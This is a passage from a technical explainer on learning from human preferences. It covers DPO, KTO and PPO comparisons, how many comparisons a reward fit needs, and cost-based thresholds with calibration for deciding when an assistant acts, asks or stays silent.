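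DPO still needs a preference dataset and still trains the policy's weights. It usually needs the supervised fine-tuning step too. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO without that step tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

*KTO* also introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which accepts single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With R for log(π/π₀) of the reply and z for the reference point, the losses are

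thumbs up: λ₁ · ( 1 − σ( β(R − z) ) )

thumbs down: λ₂ · ( 1 − σ( β(z − R) ) )

The reference point z is the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, which the method estimates from mismatched prompts and replies in the same batch. If the policy makes a good reply more likely in a crude way that also increases this divergence, z rises along with R and the loss barely improves. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ correct for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of each thumbs-down.

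Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) still did better than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after 90% of the good examples were discarded. In another test, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those in the dataset. The DPO model won 60% of the time and the KTO model won 63%, using only one reply per prompt and 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the result is better read as a tie, which is still good for KTO because it used weaker and cheaper feedback.

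The original paper on Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) reports a score of 53.5% on school maths problems, against 40.0% for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This advantage does not hold in general. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models with both methods on the same maths data and found KTO two points ahead in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but almost four points behind in one with 7 billion. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes a later alternative, binary classifier optimisation, which trains the implicit reward to tell good replies from bad ones. Its loss is never lower than the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss.

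### How DPO compares with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO slightly better than PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But the models had at most 6 billion parameters. In the dialogue test, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat its base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

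In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test and got the opposite result. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For each of five datasets of about 20,000 to 61,000 comparisons, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on the same labels. They then scored every trained model on 11 benchmarks covering facts, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

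The choice of data mattered far more. DPO training on 14 different datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Training on the worst dataset, public votes from the Chatbot Arena website, cut the safety score from 92 to 58. A dataset of 9,270 comparisons with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness did as well as one with 158,530.

On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added another 0.6, mostly through maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Using the larger reward model to pick the best of 16 replies raised the average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one, but little of this advantage carried over to the trained policy. PPO could also go wrong in more ways. When Ivison and colleagues changed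 the mix of training prompts for a Llama 3 model, its average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below DPO's 64.1.

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on replies generated by the current policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on pairs generated once at the start, on pairs from a copy of the policy updated every 10 steps, and on pairs from the current policy at every step. They also trained it with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. They labelled maths answers with an automatic checker and used a reward model to pick the best and worst replies to chat prompts.

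| Training | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat, AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | Chat, Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, pairs from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, fresh pairs every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh pairs closed most or all of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. With fresh pairs, whether DPO or GRPO scored higher on chat depended on the benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO, but their result suggests that much of PPO's advantage in earlier comparisons came from fresh replies. Fresh pairs also improved DPO for image generators. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), they beat fixed pairs on all five measures, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

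Li ran about 240 training runs with the same code and data and found that the ranking of training methods depends on model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% on school maths, imitating correct answers scored 54.4%, and DPO scored 49.1%. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9%, while imitation scored 76.4%, barely above the untrained model's 75.8%. Li did not run GRPO at that size, so it is unclear whether it would still lead. Much of the difference between methods came from whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format. The spread among five methods shrank from 19.3 points on school maths to 0.5 on harder competition problems.

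In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five methods, including DPO and PPO. They trained models on preferences about one kind of text and tested them on another, for example training on Reddit posts and testing on news articles. How they adapted the model to the new kind of text often mattered more than which method they used. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training only to imitate a larger model's summaries produced the best news summaries. This is consistent with Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that data is important, although training on these synthetic summaries also made the outputs less varied.

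### Why fixed pairs can fail

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to the replies in the dataset. If the only comparison in the running example is between the first and second replies, a policy that writes the three replies 78%, 13% and 9% of the time has the same loss as one that writes them 6%, 1% and 93% of the time, because both make the first reply six times as likely as the second. But the second policy nearly always gives a reply that nobody compared, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 3.4 nats, compared with 0.3 for the first policy. In RLHF, the KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, because training uses replies sampled from the policy itself.

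The derivation is correct, but it guarantees the RLHF optimum only if the comparisons cover everything the policy might write, and no dataset comes close to that for 500-word replies. Training can also reduce the loss by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls more, and the lost probability then goes to other text. This is one reason why, as the previous section noted, over-optimisation occurs in DPO even without a separate reward model. An explicit reward model can at least score replies that the comparisons don't cover, though less reliably.

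*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends DPO when comparisons are varied and good, and PPO when the comparisons cover too little or the policy has to explore. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that neither approach is always better, even in theory. Which one is better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is unable to represent what people want.

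The model can also overfit to mistaken labels. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, and never reaches a minimum. At β = 0.1, predicting a single label with 95% confidence means changing the relative probability of the two replies by a factor of about e^30, or ten trillion. Spread over 600 tokens, that is only about 5% per token, so a large model can easily do it, even when someone chose the label by accident. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty then limits how far they can move the policy.

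Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that more data will not remove the noise in preference data, because people disagree and change their minds. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that DPO can favour the reply that fewer people want. At β = 0.1 and with a 60–40 split, the trained model still favours the minority's choice if the starting policy was more than 58 times as likely to write it as the majority's. That is a small ratio for two long texts. An exact solution of the RLHF objective would give the same result, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

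### Fresh pairs and robust losses

The most direct remedy is to have the current policy write new replies and collect comparisons of those. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues show how much this can help, and that the policy writing the replies need not be updated at every training step. But each new pair needs a label. Training has to wait if people provide the labels, and using a reward model instead brings back a component that DPO removed, along with its errors. In these experiments, replies to chat prompts grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. Training on chat prompts alone also cut maths accuracy from 47% to 35%.

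Some methods save work by using fresh replies without labelling them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, HyPO, which learns preferences from the fixed pairs but estimates the KL penalty on new samples from the policy. In the three-reply example, this would penalise the policy that gives the third reply 93% of the time, but it would not measure whether that reply is good.

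Other remedies change the loss. IPO, which Li tested, aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. At β = 0.1 the gap is 5, or a factor of about 150 between the two ratios, instead of ten trillion. Another variant, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses as a baseline, first trains a preference model and then fits the implicit rewards to that model's scores, so the policy learns from graded targets instead of yes-or-no labels.

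Kim and colleagues instead make the loss more cautious where people are divided. If a share q of judges prefers one reply and the policy favours it too, they train as if the share were

q − √( ρ q(1 − q) )

but never below zero, where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ at 0.04, a 60% majority counts as about 50%, so the policy has almost no reason to favour either reply. A 95% majority still counts as 91%. The extra computation is negligible, and in their tests with deliberately corrupted preferences the method held up better than plain DPO. But it needs several votes per pair or an estimate of q from a model. With a single yes-or-no label, q(1 − q) is zero and the method is identical to DPO, unless the developer softens the labels by hand.

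Li's results are discouraging for new losses in general. None of 19 alternatives to DPO, including several robust ones, was significantly better at 1.5 billion parameters. Only SimPO, which drops the frozen starting policy and adjusts for length, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO was the best method tested. Modest improvements are still possible, because with five runs per method, even a four-point gain was not significant under the study's strict test. The study also used maths problems, where labels are presumably cleaner than human judgments of chat replies, so robust losses had little noise to correct.

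DPO makes training much simpler, but the decision space is as large as before. The policy still has to assign a probability to every possible reply, and training still adjusts billions of weights using comparisons that cover a tiny fraction of those replies. The owner of the shopping assistant could turn thirty corrections into thirty preference pairs and run DPO on them, but this would alter the weights behind everything the assistant writes, even though the owner only wants to change when it asks before buying ink.

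## How many comparisons a small model needs

The number of comparisons needed to fit a model depends on how many parameters are being estimated, and on whether the goal is to learn which option is better or how much better it is. Thirty corrections are far too few to determine billions of weights, but they may be enough to determine one parameter, or even five.

### One number

Suppose one reply's true score is exactly 1 higher than another's, so 73% of people prefer it. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates this gap from n comparisons. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about

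1 / √( n · p(1 − p) )

with p = 0.73. That gives 0.32 after 50 comparisons and 0.10 after about 500. Halving the error always takes four times as many comparisons.

After 25 comparisons the standard error is 0.45. An estimate of 1.0 is compatible with a gap from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the share of people who prefer the better reply could be anywhere from 53% to 87%. But the majority of 25 comparisons favours the better reply 99.3% of the time, and every 20 further comparisons cut the chance of a wrong pick by at least a factor of ten.

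Choosing the better of two models therefore takes far less data than measuring how much better it is. Suppose a rule uses a slower, more expensive model only when its answers are at least 0.8 better. If the true gap is 1, the estimate from 50 comparisons would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, and the rule would wrongly reject the slower model.

Small gaps are harder to detect. With a gap of 0.2, only 55% of people prefer the better reply, and a majority vote needs about 540 comparisons to be right 99% of the time. But a wrong pick also loses less reward when the gap is small. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, a suitable method makes the expected loss from choosing wrongly fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. The rate depends on the gaps between the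 best option and the others.

Earlier analyses had found only that the loss falls like 1/√n. The two results are compatible because the earlier analyses describe the worst case for each n. For any number of comparisons n, a gap of about 1/√n is too small to detect reliably, and missing it adds about 1/√n to the loss.

### A theorem for weighted sums

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how the error grows when the reward has d features instead of one. They assume that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward really is a weighted sum of them, and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Features and weights must also stay within known bounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ordinary fit satisfies

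error ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

when the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary. Otherwise the bound needs a small extra term. C is a constant, and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take within the bounds. If score gaps can reach 5, γ is only 0.007, compared with 0.20 for gaps up to 1, because a comparison that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little about how large the gap is. When d is large, four times as many features roughly double the bound, and four times as many comparisons halve it.

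"Error" here means the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. The theorem can't give a stronger guarantee because the data may not determine every weight. For example, if the two replies in every pair are equally long, the weight on length is multiplied by zero in every comparison. The data then determine the other weights, but any value for the weight on length fits equally well.

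The theorem extends to rankings. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is valid, but Zhu and colleagues show that fitting each ranking as a whole gives a smaller error from the same labels, given enough data. In their simulations, the advantage was larger with nine options than with four. For rewards that are not weighted sums, their bound no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulates.

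Training a policy on the fitted reward need not raise the number of human comparisons, even if the training uses millions of samples. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this for a method that asks people for a comparison only when the reward functions still consistent with earlier answers disagree. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward function is, not on how many samples the reinforcement learning needs.

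### Coverage and pessimism

A small error on the pairs in the dataset doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options, which we can think of as replies that contain a joke, a link, both or neither. A joke lowers the true score by 1 and a link raises it by 0.1.

| Reply | True score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Joke and link | −0.9 | all but one, against "joke only" |
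| Joke only | −1.0 | all of them |
| Neither | 0 | one, against "joke only" |
| Link only | 0.1 | none |

Nearly all the comparisons measure the value of a link, and only one involves the value of a joke. There is a 27% chance that the person making that comparison prefers the joke, in which case the fit gives jokes a positive weight. A greedy policy, which picks the reply with the highest estimated score, will then tell a joke every time and lose at least 1 point compared with the best reply. A million more comparisons between the two joking replies would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is.

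A pessimistic policy scores each choice using the worst weights for it within the theorem's error bound. One comparison can't rule out that jokes are very bad, so both joking replies score poorly. The link-only reply differs from the plain one only in its link, whose value the data estimate precisely. As comparisons accumulate, the policy settles on the best reply, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, estimates of the score gaps kept getting more accurate, but only the pessimistic policy improved.

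More generally, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound times a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's choices. The comparisons don't need to cover every bad option. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF works in a similar way.

Pessimism can't replace missing data. Chen and Tan prove that no method can reliably find the best option unless the feature differences it needs can be built from the differences people compared. As in the taste test, comparisons of A with B and of B with C are enough to compare A with C. Without such a chain, a pessimistic policy can still do nearly as well as the options the data cover.

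Coverage also matters in real datasets. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained four linear heads, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each head was a weighted sum of features from a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four heads on the same UltraFeedback pairs, using a separate reward model to label the better reply. The head trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time, and one trained on comparisons from Reddit was right 78.4% of the time. Two heads trained on datasets that emphasise safety were right only 74.8% and 74.0% of the time, although they had the same number of features and comparisons.

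The two safety datasets also scored lowest on Pukdee and colleagues' measure of coverage. Coverage was only part of the explanation, because the Reddit data covered the test pairs better than UltraFeedback's own training data did. But the score gaps learned from the Reddit data were smaller, which makes it easier to order a pair wrongly.

### Five weights or 4,096

A simple approximation shows how quickly the requirement grows. The log loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for fitting, and even perfect weights leave some of it, because people disagree. The *excess* log loss is what errors in the fitted weights add on new pairs. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, start from the classical result that, with plenty of data and a correct model, 2n times the excess loss follows a chi-squared distribution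 with d degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is d, so

expected excess log loss ≈ d / (2n)

Five features and 40 labels give 5/80, or about 0.06. At the same ratio of eight labels per weight, a linear head on a model with 4,096 features needs about 33,000 labels for the same result, which is nearly as many comparisons as HelpSteer3-Preference contains.

An excess of 0.06 is fairly large. If the true gap is 1 in every pair, perfect weights have a loss of 0.58 and coin flipping has a loss of 0.69. A fit can therefore gain at most 0.11 over coin flipping, and the five-feature fit loses more than half of that. Keeping 90% of the possible gain takes about 225 comparisons with five features and about 185,000 with 4,096.

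The sign of a gap is again easier to predict than its size. In the five-feature fit, the predicted gaps are typically off by about 0.8, yet roughly nine in ten would still have the right sign. For the heads that Pukdee and colleagues trained, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.20, but the best head still put 82% of pairs in the right order. Many of the 4,096 features probably also vary together, which would make the effective number of weights smaller than 4,096.

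### Where the approximation breaks

With too few comparisons, there may be no best fit. If some weighted sum predicts every label correctly, the weights grow without limit, as the gap between implicit rewards can in DPO, and the predicted probabilities approach 0% and 100%. This can happen even when the labels are random. A result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that, half the time, some weighted sum of five features correctly predicts all of ten coin flips.

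Chardon and colleagues work out how much data prevents this when the features follow a bell curve and the model is correct. A finite fit exists with probability at least 1 − δ once n exceeds a constant times

B (d + log(1/δ))

where B measures how strongly the features determine people's choices. Above that number, the excess loss is also about as small as the classical theory predicts, up to a constant. Strong preferences therefore raise the number of comparisons needed to get the probabilities right. They make the relative sizes of the weights easier to find, but the overall scale harder, because nearly unanimous answers look much the same whether the gap is 5 or 10. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply contains a link, the guarantee may cover only weak preferences, depending on how the true weights are spread across the features.

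The approximation also assumes that d is tiny compared with n. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of observations, the estimates are biased and vary far more than the textbook formulas predict, however large both numbers become. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) shows that the fit overestimates the true effects, so its probabilities are too extreme. With eight comparisons per weight, the fraction is one-eighth, which is not negligible, so 33,000 comparisons are probably too few for an ordinary fit that has to use all 4,096 features.

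### Prior data and sparsity

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The fit then always has a finite solution, and weights that the data barely constrain stay near zero. The penalty also shrinks real effects.

Prior data makes the penalty more useful by letting it pull the weights towards what earlier users wanted instead of towards zero. Suppose earlier users' gaps between brief and detailed replies averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a new user from the same population, knowing this is as informative as about 20 comparisons. After 20 comparisons of their own, the typical error is 0.36 instead of 0.50. But a user whose true gap is −1 would get an estimate near zero after those 20 comparisons, so the system would still treat them as undecided. A low-rank model of personal rewards instead uses prior data to reduce the number of weights it has to learn for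 each user.

Sparsity is the assumption that only k of the d features matter. A phone buyer may care about price and camera quality and ignore everything else, without anyone knowing in advance which features those are. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best achievable squared error then falls from the order of d/n to

(k/n) log(d/k)

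If 40 of 4,096 features are relevant, k log(d/k) is about 185. The number of comparisons needed could therefore fall by a factor of about 20, although the unknown constants make this estimate very rough.

Achieving the best rate requires searching every set of k features, which takes too much computation when d is large. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero and doesn't require knowing k. They prove that this method nearly matches the best rate if the relevant features are not too correlated with the others. Without that condition, they can guarantee only a squared error of order √(k log(d)/n), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

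With a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model and only a final layer of 2,048 weights trained, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% on two preference datasets compared with no penalty. With 800 comparisons, the fit kept 4.5% of the weights on one dataset and 4.2% on the other, or about 90 weights. With 3,200, it kept 7.5% and 7.2%, or about 150. When the whole model was trained and the penalty applied only to the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

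The experiment shows that the penalty helps when data is scarce, but it is weaker evidence that people's preferences depend on only a few features. Both cases had fewer than two comparisons per weight, so an ordinary fit could probably have matched even random labels perfectly, which made it a weak baseline. The number of weights kept also rose with the amount of data. If only a fixed set of 90 features mattered, that number should level off.

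### Errors that more data can't remove

Everything so far concerns *estimation error*, which comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as more are collected. A model that can't express the preference also has *approximation error*, which more data won't remove.

Suppose a user prefers short replies to simple questions and long replies to hard ones, with a true score gap of 1 between the two replies in each pair, and half the questions are simple. The model has two features, the reply's length and the question's difficulty. Both replies in a comparison answer the same question, so difficulty cancels and only the weight on length affects the prediction. Because the same weight applies to both kinds of question, its best value is zero, and the model predicts 50% for every pair when the true probability is 73% or 27%.

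Adding a third feature, length multiplied by difficulty, solves the problem. Using d/(2n) for the estimation error, the excess log loss is:

| Comparisons | Length and difficulty | With length × difficulty added |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.123 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 0.112 | 0.0025 |
| 4,000 | 0.111 | 0.00025 |

The smaller model never does better than coin flipping, whose excess loss here is 0.111. With n comparisons, the extra weight adds only 1/(2n) in estimation error, or 0.0125 when n is 40, so it is well worth including. A feature that lowered the best possible loss by 0.005 would not be worth including until n reached about 100.

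The mix of questions also changes what the smaller model learns. If 70% of the comparisons are about simple questions, it predicts that the user will prefer the short reply 59% of the time, whatever the question. If 70% are about hard questions, it predicts that the user will usually prefer the long reply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a related result for preferences that no Bradley-Terry reward can express, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-fitting reward for these preferences depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

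Pukdee and colleagues measured this kind of error in a simulation. They fitted Bradley-Terry models to two sets of preferences. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley-Terry model. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 points for the other, even though the fit had found the best scores about equally well for both. Corrections produce pairs in which someone has edited the rejected reply to make the preferred one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong for such pairs.

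### When a small fit is enough

A small fit can work only if the model can already produce the wanted behaviour, because a threshold or a few weights can select behaviour but not create it. The shopping assistant meets this condition, since it can already both buy and ask. For written replies, a developer can draw 64 drafts per prompt from the fixed model and check whether at least one is acceptable. This will be true of 96% of the sets if 5% of the model's replies are acceptable, but of only 6% if 0.1% are.

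The features must also capture what matters to the person. If they do, accuracy on new comparisons should keep rising with more data until it is close to how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. If accuracy levels off well below that, more labels are unlikely to help. Splitting the comparisons by a suspected missing factor can show what is wrong. In the example with short and long replies, 50 comparisons for each kind of question would put the observed 73% and 27% more than three standard errors from the predicted 50%.

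Finally, the comparisons must cover the cases that come up in use. A developer can check part of this without new labels by calculating the standard error of the predicted gap for real cases. In the example with jokes and links, this error would be very large for any choice between a joke and no joke. Collecting new comparisons from actual use is a more direct test, but it may take several hundred of them to show that a model fitted to 40 comparisons works. With 100 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

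## Setting the threshold for acting, asking or refusing

The smallest useful calibration fits one or two numbers that turn a fixed model's score into an action, as the ink-buying threshold does. A developer can try several thresholds on past cases and keep the one whose mistakes do the least harm, or turn the scores into calibrated probabilities and then calculate the threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake is.

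### Turning scores into probabilities

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits two numbers, a and b, that convert a score s into a probability:

p = σ(a·s + b)

This is logistic regression with a single feature. Fitting it means choosing the a and b that minimise the log loss on past cases with known answers. It needs few labels because it has only two parameters.

Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and divides every score by it. The probability of option k is then

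p(k) = e^(s(k)/T) / (the sum of e^(s(j)/T) over all options j)

A T above 1 makes the model less confident and a T below 1 makes it more confident, but the highest-scoring option stays the same. For two options with log-odds s, the formula reduces to σ(s/T), which is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

The shopping assistant in an earlier example reported 90% confidence on purchases that users wanted only 70% of the time. A T of 2.6 corrects this, turning 90% into 70% and 95% into 76%. But 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so with two options temperature scaling never changes a decision made at a 50% threshold. Platt scaling can change such a decision, because b shifts all the scores up or down.

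In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) tested these methods for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia. A small network used recordings of people in kitchens to predict which of 21 actions, such as reaching or pouring, would come next. It was right 40% of the time, but its confidence averaged about 80%. The researchers measured this mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.07 and Platt scaling to 0.09, with almost no change in accuracy. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, reduced it to 0.04.

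The device acts only when its confidence is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, its actions were correct 62% of the time before calibration and 80% after. Part of this gain came from acting less than half as often, and a higher threshold on the raw scores might have had the same effect. But Gaus and colleagues also report better precision when the device acts equally often with and without calibration. This is possible because, with 21 options, temperature scaling can change which cases have the highest confidence.

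With two options and one fixed threshold, calibration makes no new behaviour possible. If calibration turns a raw confidence of 90% into 70%, acting above a calibrated 70% is the same rule as acting above a raw 90%. Calibration becomes useful when the threshold comes from a formula or changes from case to case, because the formula assumes that answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. It also shows how accurate actions above a threshold will be. If confidence is off by at most 7 percentage points among the cases above a threshold of 80%, at least 73% of the actions there will be correct.

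### Calculating the threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm, meaning an unwanted action, costs C_FA, and a missed chance to help costs C_FN. If the user would welcome the action with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation sequence. Wrongly keeping it in sequence costs 1 and wrongly removing it costs β, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β), or two-thirds when β is 0.5.

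By the same rule, an owner who is happy with a 95% threshold for buying ink is behaving as if an unwanted cartridge were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary question. Preference signals are useful here because people may find it easier to react to a few examples than to name that ratio.

The idea of weighing help against the cost of interruption is much older than chatbots. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) traces it to work by Eric Horvitz in 1999. A recent version comes from Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, who separate whether the user needs help from whether they would accept it. Their method, the PRISM gate, has no connection with the PRISM dataset of individual preferences. Its two expected costs are

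acting: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

staying silent: p_accept × p_need × C_FN

so the assistant should act when

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 4, the threshold is 1/4.6, or 0.22, when help is 90% likely to be needed. It rises to 1/1.8, or 0.56, when that likelihood is only 20%. An offer with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth making in the first case but not the second.

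The formula multiplies the two probabilities, which is correct only if need and acceptance are independent given the situation. They probably aren't, since people accept help more readily when they need it. If people accepted only help they needed, the cost of staying silent would be p_accept × C_FN and the threshold would be 0.2 in both cases. The formula also assigns no cost to an accepted but unneeded offer, although reading it takes the user's time.

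Adding the option to ask gives two thresholds. Let a question cost c, an unwanted purchase cost A and a missed purchase cost M, and assume that the user answers correctly. Then the assistant should

buy if p ≥ 1 − c/A

do nothing if p ≤ c/M

and ask in between. With costs of 1, 10 and 4, it buys above 90%, asks between 25% and 90%, and does nothing below 25%. Doubling the cost of a question narrows the middle band to between 50% and 80%. Someone who hates interruptions therefore gets both more automatic purchases and more silence.

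### The PRISM gate on ProactiveBench

Fu and colleagues tested their gate on ProactiveBench, a benchmark of recorded computer activity in coding, writing and daily life. At each event, the assistant either proposes something or stays silent. The gate first quickly estimates need and acceptance. If the acceptance estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons for longer and estimates again.

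The main results use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of interventions that were right) and recall (the share of occasions for help that the assistant caught). The false-alarm rate here is the share of interventions that were wrong.

| Model | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned for the task in earlier work | 100% | 50% | 66.5 |
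| Qwen3-8B without the PRISM gate | 74% | 27% | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 28% | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with the PRISM gate | 99% | 23% | 86.6 |

The drop in false alarms from 50% to 23% is mostly due to a newer base model. Qwen3-8B without the gate was already at 27%, and the full method mainly improved recall. A majority vote of three language models decided the correct answers, and one of the three, DeepSeek-R1, was also the tuned model's teacher. Human experts gave the tuned model a similar lead over DeepSeek-R1, 84.9 to 82.1. In a separate check on 229 events, the models' vote matched the majority view of seven volunteers 89% of the time.

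The gate has only a few adjustable numbers, but its probabilities come from a much larger model. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned all 8 billion parameters of that model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. After that, they could change the gate's behaviour without further training. Increasing the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a miss raised precision from 70% to 77% and lowered recall from 100% to 90%.

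Running the slow reasoning step on about 11% of cases raised F1 from 83.1 to 88.2 and added only 20 milliseconds to near-worst-case response times. Running it on every case gave an F1 of 86.8 and took much longer. But the margin of 0.1 was the best of four tried. F1 fell to 85.4 at 0.15, and another table in the paper lists 84.4 for what appears to be the same setting. The test set also has only 233 clips, so the real gain is probably smaller than five points.

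#### When a fixed threshold did better

Fu and colleagues also tried three thresholds on the original Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning or calibration. The simplest one won clearly.

| Threshold on acceptance | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92% | 28% | 80.7 |
| From costs alone | 39% | 40% | 46.8 |
| From costs and estimated need | 72% | 32% | 70.3 |

They attribute this to poor calibration. A threshold that moves with the estimated need will move in the wrong places if those estimates are unreliable, and a fixed threshold avoids this risk. F1 also does not include the costs used to derive the other two thresholds, so there was no reason to expect either to maximise it.

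Part of the result may simply come from a different formula in the code. Since p_need can't exceed 1, the derived threshold that includes need is always at least as high as the one based on costs alone. With the same costs it should therefore catch fewer cases, yet its recall was almost twice as high. The code's default formula, given in an appendix, equals one minus the derived threshold. This makes the gate stricter when need is high and would produce the order of recall in the table. Later tests, however, including the one with different costs, match the derived formula. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against cost-based thresholds, and it doesn't isolate the effect of poor calibration.

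Calibration itself raised F1 modestly, by 0.9 points in one comparison and 1.5 in another. The fine-tuned model was underconfident, with fitted temperatures of 0.5 for need and 0.7 for acceptance. Temperature scaling nearly halved both calibration errors, from 22% to 12% and from 13% to 7%. Fu and colleagues write that cost-based thresholds beat fixed ones after fine-tuning, but none of their tables includes results for a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the fine-tuned model.

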